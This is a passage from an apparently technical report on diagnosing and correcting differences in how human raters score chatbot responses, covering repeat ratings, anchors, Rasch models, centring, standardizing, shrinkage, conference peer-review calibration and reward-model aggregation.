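These categories depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes, largely because they could not think of a preference that anyone might have about such replies. Some of those scores may instead come from participants who left the slider in the middle. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, and PRISM's participants could not see the number they were choosing.

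The 44 cases also don't show how common the problem is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent and don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores. In a broader count, they found large score differences in 136 of 683 pairs of similar prompts, but the responses differed in more than half of those 136 pairs, so the participant may have liked one better.

#### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

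Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The ratings come from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100. The researchers split the raters at the median inconsistency, repeatedly drew five raters at a time, and used 50 as the boundary between harmless and harmful.

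The 18.6% figure is unclear. The paper's appendix counts 17 prompts whose verdict changed when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the analysis covered 150 prompts, the 17 would be about 11%, and only the two counts combined would come close to 18.6%.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody in PluriHarms scored a prompt twice, so the measure of inconsistency relies on a rater's scores for different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm. It divides the variance of those scores by the variance of randomly chosen scores from the same rater. Suppose one rater gives 10 to a request for safety advice about self-injury and 95 to a request for methods, while another gives both requests 95. The first rater will tend to look less consistent, but may only be distinguishing between the two requests.

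The half of raters who scored as less consistent on this measure gave harm ratings that averaged 13 points lower than the other half's, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction instead of averaging out, but they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. It is just as possible that the filter removes people with more permissive opinions. A developer who wants to filter raters should test their consistency by having them rate the same items again.

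Rewording an item is a useful variation on repeating it. Ghafouri and colleagues compared three pairs of PluriHarms prompts they considered equivalent, and found that 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels. But the average ratings of these two prompts differed by 15 points, so many raters may have seen a real difference between them. A developer should have other people confirm that two wordings mean the same thing before treating different scores as inconsistent.

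#### Temporary states

If all of Omar's repeated scores are about a point lower than before, random error is probably not the cause. His shift may have drifted, as shifts did over seven weeks in the calibration survey, or he may be tired or upset. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could change what raters reward. Since colleagues often share those conditions, many of them could change in the same direction, and comparing them with one another would not reveal the change.

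This hypothesis comes with a plan for testing it, but the effect has not been measured. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, though the same workers may also rate chatbots. Repeat ratings can detect a temporary state only if the rater is in a different state the second time, so it would help to schedule them on different days and after different kinds of work.

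### Is the rater low on items that should not divide people?

If Omar's scores are stable, the developer can compare them with his scores for anchors. Suppose the other raters average 7 on chatbot responses and 6 on the anchors, and Omar averages 4 on the responses:

| Omar's average on the anchors | Gap on the anchors | What it suggests about his three-point gap on the responses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | Scale use accounts for all of it |
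| 5 | −1 | Scale use accounts for one point and opinion for two |
| 6 | 0 | Opinion accounts for all of it |
| 1 | −5 | He scores very low but likes the responses more than others do |

Omar's gap is so large that a few anchors are informative. If he rates as inconsistently as the people in the calibration survey, we can estimate his shift from five anchors with a typical error of about 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 10. That is precise enough to distinguish a three-point shift from no shift, but not to detect a one-point shift.

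Typical scores on the anchors are harder to interpret than low ones, because a rater's way of using the scale carries over only partly from one subject to another. Omar may score circles and train stories like everyone else but still give chatbot responses low scores out of habit.

Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest including "clear case" items, such as obviously wrong or off-topic responses, to measure how much attentive raters vary. These items are good for catching people who don't read, like the PRISM participant who gave 91 to a response that only repeated the prompt. But they measure a shift poorly, because if everyone gives a hopeless response a 1, Omar has no room to go lower and will look like an ordinary scorer.

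### Is the gap the same on every kind of item?

The next step is to sort the responses by kind and compare the gaps. In the first table of the report, Ines averages 2 on responses with a disclaimer, where Ruth averages 8. On the other responses, both average 8. Subtracting one gap from the other gives

(2 − 8) − (8 − 8) = −6

For Omar, who averages 5 on both kinds, the same calculation gives

(5 − 8) − (5 − 8) = 0

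A shift and a general opinion both cancel out of such comparisons, so Ines's −6 must come from her view of disclaimers, or possibly from a different reading of the question. Omar's result is zero, so his low scores could come from his shift, his general opinion, or both.

Psychometricians call a difference like Ines's "differential rater functioning." They have methods for detecting it when most raters, unlike Ruth and Ines, have not scored the same items.

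#### Who sees hate in which comments

In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) applied three such methods to the hate speech data from the previous section to find out whether people see more hate in comments aimed at their own group. For each comment, raters answered ten questions, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence, and identified the groups it targeted. They also described themselves. The paper calls a rater who sees more hate "sensitive", which is the opposite of severe in these data.

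For the first method, they fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, so each of the 4,276 raters who had rated both kinds got two severity estimates. For the median Black rater, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people as when an equally hateful comment targeted white people. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97.

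Only the comparison between the two groups of raters is reliable, because separate fits may not share a zero point. A different zero point would change both the 1.42 and the 0.97 but not their ratio, which is about 1.46. If a white rater had an even chance of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, odds 1.46 times as high would give a Black rater a 59% chance. The difference is modest, and both groups included many people who leaned each way, so a rater's race is a weak guide to how that person rates.

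The second method uses a single model and adjusts each rater's severity for each target group. More Black raters than white raters were especially sensitive to comments aimed at Black people, and the reverse was true of comments aimed at white people. The results correlated strongly with those of the first method (0.77). Most individual adjustments, however, were not significantly different from zero, which is unsurprising given an average of only about six relevant comments per rater. A developer who wants to know about Omar in particular needs far more ratings from him.

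To get around the shortage, the third method estimates one adjustment for each combination of the rater's race and the target's race, using 55,603 ratings. Raters in most groups were more sensitive to comments about their own group. The effect was statistically significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters, but not for Latinx raters, who had supplied plenty of ratings, or for the smaller groups. (At one point the paper describes Black and white raters as "more lenient" toward comments targeting their own group, but its results show the opposite.)

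A model that gives each rater a single severity could not reproduce this pattern. In the Rasch model, two raters' log-odds on the same comment differ by the difference in their severities, which is the same for every comment. If Black raters merely chose higher numbers than white raters, they would do so just as much for comments aimed at white people.

We can't tell from this pattern why people differ or who is right. Members of a targeted group may find an insult more hurtful than others do, or they may recognise one that others miss. Outsiders can also mistake a group's use of a slur it has reclaimed for hate. Sachdeva and colleagues would like majority raters to become as sensitive as minority raters, which treats minority ratings as the standard, but the test can't show whether that standard is the right one.

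#### Ceilings and thresholds that imitate disagreement

Uneven gaps can also arise between raters with the same tastes. As the worked example of the Rasch model showed, the gap between a severe rater and a mild one narrows near the top of the scale. If a chatbot's code is excellent and its poems are fairly good, Omar will seem to dislike poems. Comparing severities in logits instead of points avoids this mistake.

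A rater who prefers the middle of the scale creates a different problem. Take two raters of average severity on a scale from 1 to 4, one with thresholds of −2, 0 and 2 and the other with thresholds of −4, 0 and 4. The expected scores are:

| Quality of the response | Ordinary thresholds | Wide thresholds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.02 | 2.23 | +0.21 |
| 1 | 2.98 | 2.77 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 3.71 | 3.22 | −0.48 |

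The second rater seems generous to poor responses and harsh on good ones. If the good responses are mostly code, the rater can appear to dislike code, even in a Rasch model with the same thresholds for all raters. A small stretch has a similar effect.

The models in the hate speech study used the same thresholds for all raters. This could explain the difference between Black and white raters if the two groups used extreme answers differently and one set of comments was more hateful than the other. But the study found a similar tendency in other racial groups, and related differences by gender and political ideology. For shared thresholds to explain all of these, differences in how groups use extreme answers would have to coincide with differences between sets of comments each time, so real disagreement is the better explanation.

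One comment from the same study shows how low scores can mislead. More than 50 people rated an insult aimed at a Black person. Black raters found it more disrespectful, insulting, humiliating and hateful than white raters did, but the two groups gave similar ratings for violence. They may have agreed about the violence, but because the comment contained no threat, most answers were probably near the bottom of that scale, where even a large shift would hardly show.

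To guard against these effects, a developer can compare kinds of response at the same level of quality, away from both ends of the scale. With enough ratings, the developer can also estimate separate thresholds for each rater. The developer should choose the kinds before looking at the gaps, since a search through dozens of them will turn up some differences by chance. If the developer notices a pattern only afterwards, they can check whether it recurs in a new batch of responses.

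### What do choices, decisions and reasons add?

#### Forced choices

Raters can say which of two responses is better without using a rating scale. If Ines keeps choosing the response without a disclaimer, the way she uses the scale can't be the reason. But her choices between two chatbot responses don't show what she thinks of chatbots in general, because she could find both responses poor and still say which is better.

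A developer could learn more by including answers from human experts, without telling raters who wrote them. If Omar prefers the human answer much more often than Ruth does, he thinks less of the chatbot relative to human writing. If he chooses as Ruth does, his three-point gap is more likely to come from how he uses the scale, though he could instead have a low opinion of both the chatbot's answers and the experts'.

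Choices and scores often conflict, so one mismatch means little. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual responses and, separately, choices between pairs of the same responses. In 58% of 500 comparisons by human annotators, the choice did not match the one implied by the scores. Ties probably account for some of this. The annotators gave many responses a 7, and two 7s count as "equal" even if someone choosing directly would prefer one of them. Annotators also seemed to value different things in the two tasks, such as detail when scoring and accuracy when choosing. The developer should check whether Ruth has just as many mismatches as Omar before reading much into his.

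#### Acceptance decisions

The developer can also ask raters whether they would send a response to a customer without changes. Suppose Ruth would send 80 of 100 responses and Omar would send 78 of the same 100, though he scores them three points lower. Omar probably finds them about as good as Ruth does but uses lower numbers. If he would send only 35, he probably thinks they are worse than Ruth does.

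This evidence is stronger if the rater must do extra work when he rejects a response, such as rewriting it. Otherwise Omar may reject responses as freely as he gives low scores. Even then, he may think as well of the writing as other raters do but have a stricter idea of what a customer deserves.

#### Written reasons

Two raters who notice the same fault may score it differently, and their written explanations can show this. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to use such explanations to improve scores. Eight crowd workers rated answers to questions about news articles as complete or as missing minor, major or all information, and explained each rating. Some were much stricter than others. On one set of answers, a lenient worker rated 69% "complete" and 5% "missing all", while a strict one rated 48% "complete" and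 32% "missing all".

Wadhwa and colleagues gave each label and explanation to GPT-4, which used a scoring guide to give a score out of 100. Minor omissions lose 5 to 30 points, and major ones lose at least 40. The researchers wrote the guide after the workers had finished, using 20 of the judgments to see which distinctions mattered. Three experts then applied the same guide to 145 judgments. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average score by a mean of 8.1 points, compared with 10.1 when the four labels were simply converted to 100, 70, 30 and 0.

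Most of that improvement came from choosing better numbers for the labels, and the explanations added little. When Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each score with GPT-4's average score for the same label, the error was 8.4, almost as low. Agreement between workers hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.33 before rescaling and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted finer scores that preserved real differences of opinion.

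The method also preserves much of the difference in strictness. Under the guide, an answer with minor omissions scores at least 70 points, and one with major omissions scores at most 60. If two workers describe the same omission but one calls it minor and the other major, their scores must differ by at least 10 points. The method also doesn't rescale "complete" and "missing all", the two labels on which the strict and lenient workers differed most.

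A better way to diagnose a single rater would be to have a third person read Omar's and Ruth's reasons without their scores and estimate how good each response was. If the estimates match but Omar's scores are three points lower, he is probably using lower numbers for the same opinion. If his reasons describe more faults, or worse ones, he probably disagrees with her. Raters should write the reason before they give the score, because someone who has already given a 4 may look for a fault to justify it. In Wadhwa's study, an independent judge found 87% of the workers' explanations plausible, but a plausible reason may not be the one that led to the score.

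### Deciding what the low scores mean

The table below assumes that the developer wants raters' own opinions and has enough ratings to rule out chance. If raters are instead meant to apply a written standard, a real disagreement is a reason to check the guidelines and the rater's training.

| Results | Most likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated scores vary widely in both directions | No settled opinion, carelessness or an unclear question | Improve the question, and don't interpret single scores |
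| Repeated scores all move in the same direction | A temporary state or a change in the shift | Estimate the shift separately for each session |
| Stable, and equally low on anchors and on every kind of response | Scale use | Remove the shift estimated from the anchors |
| Stable, ordinary on anchors, and low on some kinds of response at the same level of quality | Disagreement about those kinds | Keep the difference |
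| Stable, low on anchors, and even lower on some kinds of response | Scale use and disagreement together | Remove only the part that also appears on the anchors |
| The gap grows or shrinks as responses get better, whatever their kind | Stretch, thresholds or the end of the scale | Allow for these, then compare the kinds again |
| Stable, ordinary on neutral anchors, and equally low on everything else | Unknown | Analyse the ratings with and without a correction |

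None of the tests can resolve the last case. Suppose Omar scores circles and train stories like everyone else, but gives every text three points less than Ruth does, whatever its subject and whether a chatbot or a person wrote it. He may be a demanding reader, or an earlier employer may have taught him to save 9s and 10s for flawless writing, a habit that doesn't affect how he scores circles.

If a rater scores every text lower than Ruth does by the same amount, he may have stricter standards, or he may share her opinions and use lower numbers for them. His scores would be stable in both cases if he rated the texts again. Comparing his scores across kinds of text wouldn't distinguish the two explanations. Neither would asking him to choose between texts, because he would make the same choices as Ruth; lowering every score equally doesn't change which text scores higher. If he refused to send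 many of the responses to customers, he might be applying a stricter idea of what is acceptable. A written reason such as "good, but nothing special" would fit both explanations.

If both raters have scored every response in a set, the developer can pick the one with the highest total without knowing whether Omar's three-point difference reflects his opinion or how he uses the scale. The developer does need to know this to tell whether some users are unhappy with the chatbot. Omar's average is 5 if the difference is opinion and 8 if it is scale use, and the developer should report both figures.

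## What centring, standardizing and ranking keep and remove

Whether or not a developer has found out why a rater's scores are low, the scores still have to be combined. The usual corrections are simple enough to work through by hand. Take three raters, P, Q and R, who score the same four responses from 1 to 10:

| Rater | A | B | C | D | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
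| P | 8 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1.58 |
| Q | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1.58 |
| R | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

Q's scores are always three points below P's. R's scores hardly vary, and R slightly prefers B and D, which P and Q like least.

### Centring

Centring subtracts each rater's own average from that rater's scores:

| Rater | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Q | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
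| R | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

P and Q now have identical scores. Centring preserves every comparison within a rater, so P still puts C three points above B, and R still puts B one point above C. In the scoring equation, centring removes the shift and the general opinion together and keeps particular tastes.

Centring loses information when a score has a meaning of its own. Suppose that 5 or more means a response is acceptable. By that standard, P accepted all four responses and Q accepted only A and C. The developer returns the centred scores to the original scale by adding 5.5, the average of all eight scores. Both raters then have 6.5, 4.5, 7.5 and 3.5, so P no longer seems to accept B and D. If Q shares P's opinions but gives lower numbers, the new scores are wrong about Q as well, because Q also found B and D acceptable.

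The result also depends on who else is on the panel. If another rater with P's scores joined, the joint average would rise to 6, and B would score exactly 5 for every rater and pass.

### Standardizing

Standardizing goes one step further and divides the centred scores by the rater's standard deviation. The results are called z-scores, and they have the same average and the same spread for every rater. P and Q remain identical, so the interesting case is P and R:

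| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's z-score | 0.63 | −0.63 | 1.26 | −1.26 |
| R's z-score | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum of z-scores | −0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Sum of original scores | 14 | 13 | 15 | 12 |

C ranks above B on the original scores, but B ranks above C on the z-scores. P puts C three points above B, while R puts B one point above C, so B should win only if one of R's points is worth more than three of P's. Standardizing makes one of R's points worth 1.58 / 0.5, or 3.16, of P's, so B wins narrowly.

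That rate is right if R feels as strongly about these responses as P does but uses a narrower range of scores. If R hardly minds which response users get, standardizing inflates a faint preference until it overrides P's. Anchors may help the developer tell which is true. If R spreads scores for the anchors as widely as P does, the narrow spread on chatbot responses probably reflects mild preferences, and the developer should keep it. A developer who standardizes only to give every rater an equal say doesn't need to know how strongly R feels.

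Standardizing can also reduce the weight of a strong objection. In the report's first table, Ines gave 9, 2, 7 and 2 (standard deviation 3.08), and Ruth gave 9, 8, 7 and 8 (standard deviation 0.71). After standardizing, Ines's largest difference, seven points between a response with a disclaimer and one without, becomes 2.3 standard deviations, while Ruth's two-point difference between responses 1 and 3 becomes 2.8. Ruth's mild preference therefore counts for more than the dislike that spread out Ines's scores.

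Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies errors. If R had given A a 7 instead of a 6 by mistake, the sum of z-scores would put A first and C third. In the original scores, the same mistake would only have raised A to a tie with C.

### Rescaling to the range, and ranking

Another common correction sets each rater's lowest score to 0 and highest to 1. P's scores become 0.75, 0.25, 1 and 0, and R's become 0, 1, 0 and 1. This removes the same things as standardizing, but it relies on two scores per rater, so a single odd response can change the outcome. If both raters gave a very bad fifth response, E, a score of 1, P's range would grow from four points to eight, and R's from one point to six. B led C by 1.25 to 1 without E, but C would now lead B by 1.83 to 1.63, even though neither rater had changed their mind about B or C. With z-scores, the lead would also switch from B to C,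 since a standard deviation also depends on which responses the rater happens to see.

Ranking keeps the order of a rater's scores and discards everything else. Scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6 become the same ranking as 9, 3, 2 and 1, although the second rater seems to think only one response is any good. Percentiles, like those in *ReasonEdit*, are ranks on another scale and discard the same information. But rankings aren't affected by irregular habits that shifting and stretching the scores can't correct, such as never giving a 7.

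If the best response gets 4 points and the worst 1, and tied responses share their points equally, P gives A, B, C and D 3, 2, 4 and 1 points, and R gives them 1.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 3.5. The same eight scores can now produce three different verdicts:

| Method for combining P and R | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 14 | 13 | 15 | 12 | C |
| Centred scores | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | C |
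| z-scores | −0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 | −0.26 | B |
| Scores rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | B |
| Ranks | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | B and C tie |

Rankings taken from scores are also not a substitute for asking raters to choose between two responses afresh, which can produce a different order.

### Can scores on unknown scales beat rankings?

Wang and Shah prove that, in at least one setting, raters' scores contain useful information beyond their rankings, even if we know nothing about how the raters use the scale. They cite many researchers who concluded that only the rankings can be trusted in that case.

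Suppose that P and Q each score only one of the responses A and B, and that a coin toss decides who gets which. Each rater would give a better response a higher score, but the developer knows nothing else about their scales. Since nobody has scored both responses, there are no rankings to use, and a guess is right half the time. The scores from the table give two possible outcomes:

| Coin toss | A's score | B's score | Higher score |
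|---|---|---|---|
| P gets A and Q gets B | 8 | 3 | A, by 5 points |
| P gets B and Q gets A | 5 | 6 | B, by 1 point |

A is the better response because both raters would score it above B. But each rater scores only one response, and the generous rater gives the higher score whichever response they get. Choosing the response with the higher score therefore finds A in only one of the two possible assignments, which is no better than guessing. The gap between the scores is larger when that choice is right, because the rater's generosity adds to the difference in quality. When the generous rater gets B, the two partly cancel out.

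Wang and Shah exploit this with a rule that usually picks the higher score, and does so more reliably as the gap grows. For a gap of g, one version picks the higher score with probability

½ × [1 + g / (1 + g)]

The rule picks A 92% of the time when the gap is 5 and 25% of the time when the gap is 1. On average it is right about 58% of the time.

The general proof is short. Let x be the better response and z the worse one, and let f and h be the two raters' scoring functions, so that f(x) is the score the first rater would give x. Because both raters give x a higher score than z,

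f(x) + h(x) > f(z) + h(z)

which we can rearrange to

f(x) − h(z) > f(z) − h(x)

The left side is how far x leads if the first rater gets it. The right side is how far z leads if the first rater gets z instead. The lead in favour of the truth is always the larger of the two. Now let p(d) be the probability of choosing a response that leads by d, where d is negative if the response is behind. As long as p always rises with d, and p(d) + p(−d) = 1, the chance of being right is

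½ × [1 + p(f(x) − h(z)) − p(f(z) − h(x))]

This is more than one half, whatever the scoring functions are.

Chance is essential to the rule. Wang and Shah show that no rule without it can guarantee better than 50% accuracy for every pair of raters. For example, a rule that chooses the higher score if the gap exceeds three points and the lower score otherwise would always be right for P and Q, but always wrong for two raters who use the scale identically and score the responses one point apart.

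Adding raters doesn't fix the ordinary methods. If half of a large panel scores A and the other half scores B, comparing the averages can still be no better than guessing, because one rater with enormous scores may decide the result in favour of whichever response that rater receives. Comparing medians can fail too. Pairing each rater of A with a rater of B, applying the random rule to every pair, and taking a majority vote does work. Wang and Shah also extend the result to ranking many items when each rater scores two of them, assuming every true order is equally likely beforehand.

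The rule above is guaranteed to be right more than 50% of the time, but the margin can be tiny. If one rater's scores were 100 points higher than another's and the responses differed by one point, it would be right 50.005% of the time. The rule also loses accuracy when raters need no correction. In Wang and Shah's simulation with two raters who used the scale identically, it reduced errors by about 25% compared with guessing, so it was still wrong more than a third of the time. Choosing the higher score would never have been wrong. With one rater's scores shifted upwards, the rule reduced errors by about 9%.

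The proof also assumes random assignment and raters who agree on which response is better. P and R disagree about A and B, so they have no shared ranking for the rule to recover. The result gives only weak support for using a random rule to choose a chatbot, but it is a good reason to keep the original scores after converting them to ranks, because the sizes of the differences between scores carry some information even when the scales are unknown.

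### When raters receive different responses

Centring is safe for P, Q and R because they scored the same four responses. Suppose instead that P scores only A and C, giving them 8 and 9, and that a fourth rater, S, scores B and D. S has the same opinions as P and uses the scale in the same way, so S gives them 6 and 5. The scores need no correction. If the developer centres them anyway, using averages of 8.5 for P and 5.5 for S, the result is

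| Response | Original score | Centred score |
|---|---|---|
| A (scored by P) | 8 | −0.5 |
| C (scored by P) | 9 | 0.5 |
| B (scored by S) | 6 | 0.5 |
| D (scored by S) | 5 | −0.5 |

B has caught up with C, and D with A. Centring has treated S as harsh for receiving worse responses.

Machine learning conferences choose papers largely from reviewers' scores, and each reviewer sees only a few papers. In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, warned reviewers not to assume that the papers they received were an unbiased sample, and not to balance their scores. A reviewer who followed this advice and received four bad papers would rightly have a low average score.

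In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the roughly 6,000 scores from that year. They split each score into the paper's quality, which all reviewers see alike, an offset that is the same for all of a reviewer's papers, and the reviewer's own opinion of that particular paper. Centring tries to remove the offset, which had a variance of 0.24, while quality and individual opinion each had a variance of about 1.28.

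From these figures we can estimate when centring helps. If papers are assigned at random, the average of n papers differs from the reviewer's true offset by an error with a variance of

(1.28 + 1.28) / n = 2.56 / n

Most reviewers had about four papers, which makes the error variance 0.64. Centring would therefore remove an offset with a variance of 0.24 but add an error with more than twice that variance. It starts to help more than it harms at about 11 papers per reviewer.

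#### Shrinkage

The remedy for having few ratings is to apply only part of the correction, as with a shift estimated from few anchors. This is called shrinkage, because it shrinks each estimated offset towards zero, which is where a rater with the group's average level would be. With the NeurIPS variances, the part to apply is

0.24 / (0.24 + 2.56/n)

A reviewer whose four scores average three points below everyone else's would get a correction of 27% of three points, or about 0.8. The table gives the error variance that remains under each policy:

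| Papers per reviewer | No correction | Full centring | Part of the correction to apply | Shrunken correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 2.56 | 9% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 27% | 0.17 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 51% | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 79% | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 97% | 0.01 |

If each reviewer scores only one paper, full centring turns every score into zero and leaves no information. Shrinkage makes a small adjustment instead and approaches full centring as ratings accumulate. An AI rater who has scored 300 randomly assigned responses needs little shrinkage, but the developer should estimate the variances from the actual ratings before relying on these percentages.

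The calculation uses only each reviewer's average. If others have scored the same papers, a model can partly distinguish a harsh reviewer from one who received weak papers, as severity models do in exams. Even if every paper's quality were known exactly, four papers would justify only 43% of the correction, because the reviewer's opinions of those four papers would still add error to the estimate.

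Shrinkage leaves most of a very harsh rater's harshness uncorrected if they have few ratings. It also protects only against random error in a rater's average. If Omar scores 300 responses that all come from the weaker chatbot, his average will be low because of the chatbot, and the formula will still apply 97% of a mistaken correction.

### How corrections have fared at conferences

NeurIPS has used calibrated scores since at least 2002, when John Platt, then an area chair, introduced a statistical model for calibration. Area chairs oversee the reviewers of a group of papers and help decide which to accept. According to *reviewer calibration for nips*, a 2014 post by Neil Lawrence, area chairs saw the original and corrected scores side by side and used both.

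The 2014 version of the model treats the offsets as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, which produces the shrinkage described above. The model removes the estimated offset from a score but keeps the reviewer's opinion of each paper, so someone who dislikes purely theoretical papers still scores them low. The organizers also drew 1,000 sets of plausible corrected scores from the model and counted how often each paper would have been accepted, so area chairs could see which decisions were close. The previous year's organizers had tried adding reviewers' stated confidence to the model, but it did not improve predictions of scores left out of the fitting.

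There was never much for the calibration to gain. If three reviewers score each paper, shared quality accounts for about 72% of the variation in the papers' average scores:

1.28 / [1.28 + (0.24 + 1.28)/3] ≈ 0.72

Removing every reviewer's offset perfectly would raise this figure to 75%, while adding a fourth reviewer without correcting any scores would raise it to 77%. Most disagreement at the conference was about particular papers, and neither centring nor the NeurIPS model removes that kind of disagreement.

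Two independent committees reviewed some of the 2014 papers, and their calibrated scores had a correlation of 0.55. This doesn't show that calibration helped, since their original scores might have agreed just as well. Cortes and Lawrence also compared calibrated scores with later citations and found no correlation among accepted papers and a weak one of 0.22 among rejected papers. Citations are a poor measure of quality, and accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, so this is only mild evidence against the scores and no evidence for the correction.

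Other organizers have reported poor results from normalization. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a programme chair of ICML 2012: "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful." The four-paper calculation shows how this could happen if the normalization was close to full centring. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) reports that programme chairs who tried correcting scores by algorithm found the results unsatisfactory. These are organizers' impressions, not controlled tests, but none of the sources in this group reports a controlled test with a better result.

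Scarpiniti and Comminiello (2026) describe a cautious use of the method in *The IJCNN 2025 Review Process*. The conference had 5,526 submissions and 18,996 reviews, and the average reviewer handled about 2.4 papers. The organizers ranked the papers twice, once with the original scores and once with scores corrected by the NeurIPS model. If both rankings put a paper clearly on the same side of the acceptance line, they accepted or rejected it. If the rankings disagreed, they went back to the written reviews and the area chair's advice. The paper does not report whether this led to better decisions, but the procedure limits the damage a bad correction can do. A developer could similarly compare two chatbots with and without normalization, and read a sample of the responses if the winner changes.

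#### Offsets that are not habits

An offset may have causes unrelated to how a person uses numbers. At NeurIPS 2022, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, asked people to rate the quality of reviews from 1 to 7, and fitted the same kind of model to 24,638 ratings. The variance of the offsets was 0.43 to 0.46 times the variance of quality for reviewers, area chairs and outside experts, compared with 0.19 times for the 2014 paper scores. For authors rating reviews of their own papers, it was 0.78 times.

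Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of reviews in which the same author had rated one review that recommended accepting their paper and one that recommended rejecting it. The two reviews in a pair were similar in length, and other people had judged them similar in quality. Authors rated the unfavourable review 1.4 points lower on average. An author whose paper received only unfavourable reviews could therefore look like a harsh rater. Subtracting that author's average would be sensible if the aim were to judge the reviews, but it would remove the information needed to find out which authors felt badly treated.

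#### Groups of raters who score different subjects

Comparisons are even harder when whole groups of raters see different items. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, examined 50,289 ICLR conference submissions from 2021 to 2026. Reviewers overlap only partly between research topics. Among papers with an average score of about 5, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 52.6%, and the five with the lowest averaged 6.6%. Those are the extremes among 55 topics over six years. In 2026 alone, the typical difference between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points.

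Area chairs may have been allowing for local scoring habits, or they may have known something about the papers that the scores didn't reflect. Xu and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data. The 20 topics with the lowest acceptance rates had average scores 0.62 points lower than the 20 with the highest. Centring the scores within each topic would remove that difference, which is right only if it comes from harsher reviewers rather than worse papers.

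AI developers face the same choice when doctors rate medical answers and programmers rate code. Shrinking each doctor's offset towards the average doctor's does not correct for any difference in how the two professions use the scale, so the developer still needs anchors or shared raters to link the two groups.

#### Adding a known order

One newer correction, the Isotonic Mechanism, uses information from outside the reviewers' scores. Authors who submit several papers rank them by quality, and the organizers adjust the review scores as little as possible to fit the ranking. Suppose an author ranks three papers X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and their average scores are 5, 7 and 4. The closest scores that fit this ranking are 6, 6 and 4. Xu and colleagues report that the method reduced score error in an experiment at ICML 2023, and that ICML adopted it as policy for 2026.

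AI responses have no author with a comparable view, but a developer can sometimes create two responses whose correct order is known, for instance by inserting a factual error into a copy of a good answer. If a rater's scores often reverse that order, the cause is more likely to be random error or a misunderstanding than an unusual scale. The method is less suitable for differences of taste, because nobody can supply an order that is correct for everyone.

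### Choosing a correction

The last row of the table is for cases like P's acceptance of B and D, where the level of a score matters and subtracting an average would remove it.

| Correction | What it assumes | What it removes | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Raters use the scale alike, or their offsets cancel out | Nothing | Everyone scored the same responses and only the highest total matters |
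| Centring | Raters received equally good responses on average | The shift and the general opinion | Raters have many randomly assigned responses, and only differences between responses matter |
| Shrunken centring | As for centring, and most raters' offsets lie near the group's average | Part of the shift and general opinion, and more of both as ratings accumulate | Raters have few ratings each, but assignment was random |
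| Standardizing | Raters' opinions vary equally widely | The shift, the general opinion, the stretch and differences in how much raters care | Anchors show that raters stretch the scale differently, or the developer wants to give raters equal influence |
| Rescaling to each rater's range | Each rater's best and worst responses mean the same to all of them | The same as standardizing, but with more sensitivity to extreme scores | Everyone scored a clearly excellent and a clearly terrible response |
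| Ranking | Only the order of a rater's scores is trustworthy | All levels and the sizes of all differences | Raters scored the same responses on irregular scales, and the strength of a preference doesn't matter |
| Subtracting a shift measured with anchors | Raters use the scale for anchors as they do for responses | The shift, but not the general opinion | The developer needs to know whether raters find responses acceptable |

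## Combining raters who differ into a reward model

A reward model usually gives each response one score, even when raters disagree about it. Suppose 100 people rate two responses. Sixty give A one point more than B, and the other forty give B three points more than A. If the developer trains a reward model to make its squared error as small as possible, the model will learn to predict the average rating. On average, B leads by

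(40 × 3 − 60 × 1) / 100 = 0.6 points

B wins by 120 points to 60 when the raw ratings are totaled. If the developer first rescales each person's two scores to run from 0 to 1, every preference counts for one point and A wins by 60 to 40. A chatbot trained on the raw ratings will learn to write more like B, and one trained on the rescaled ratings more like A.

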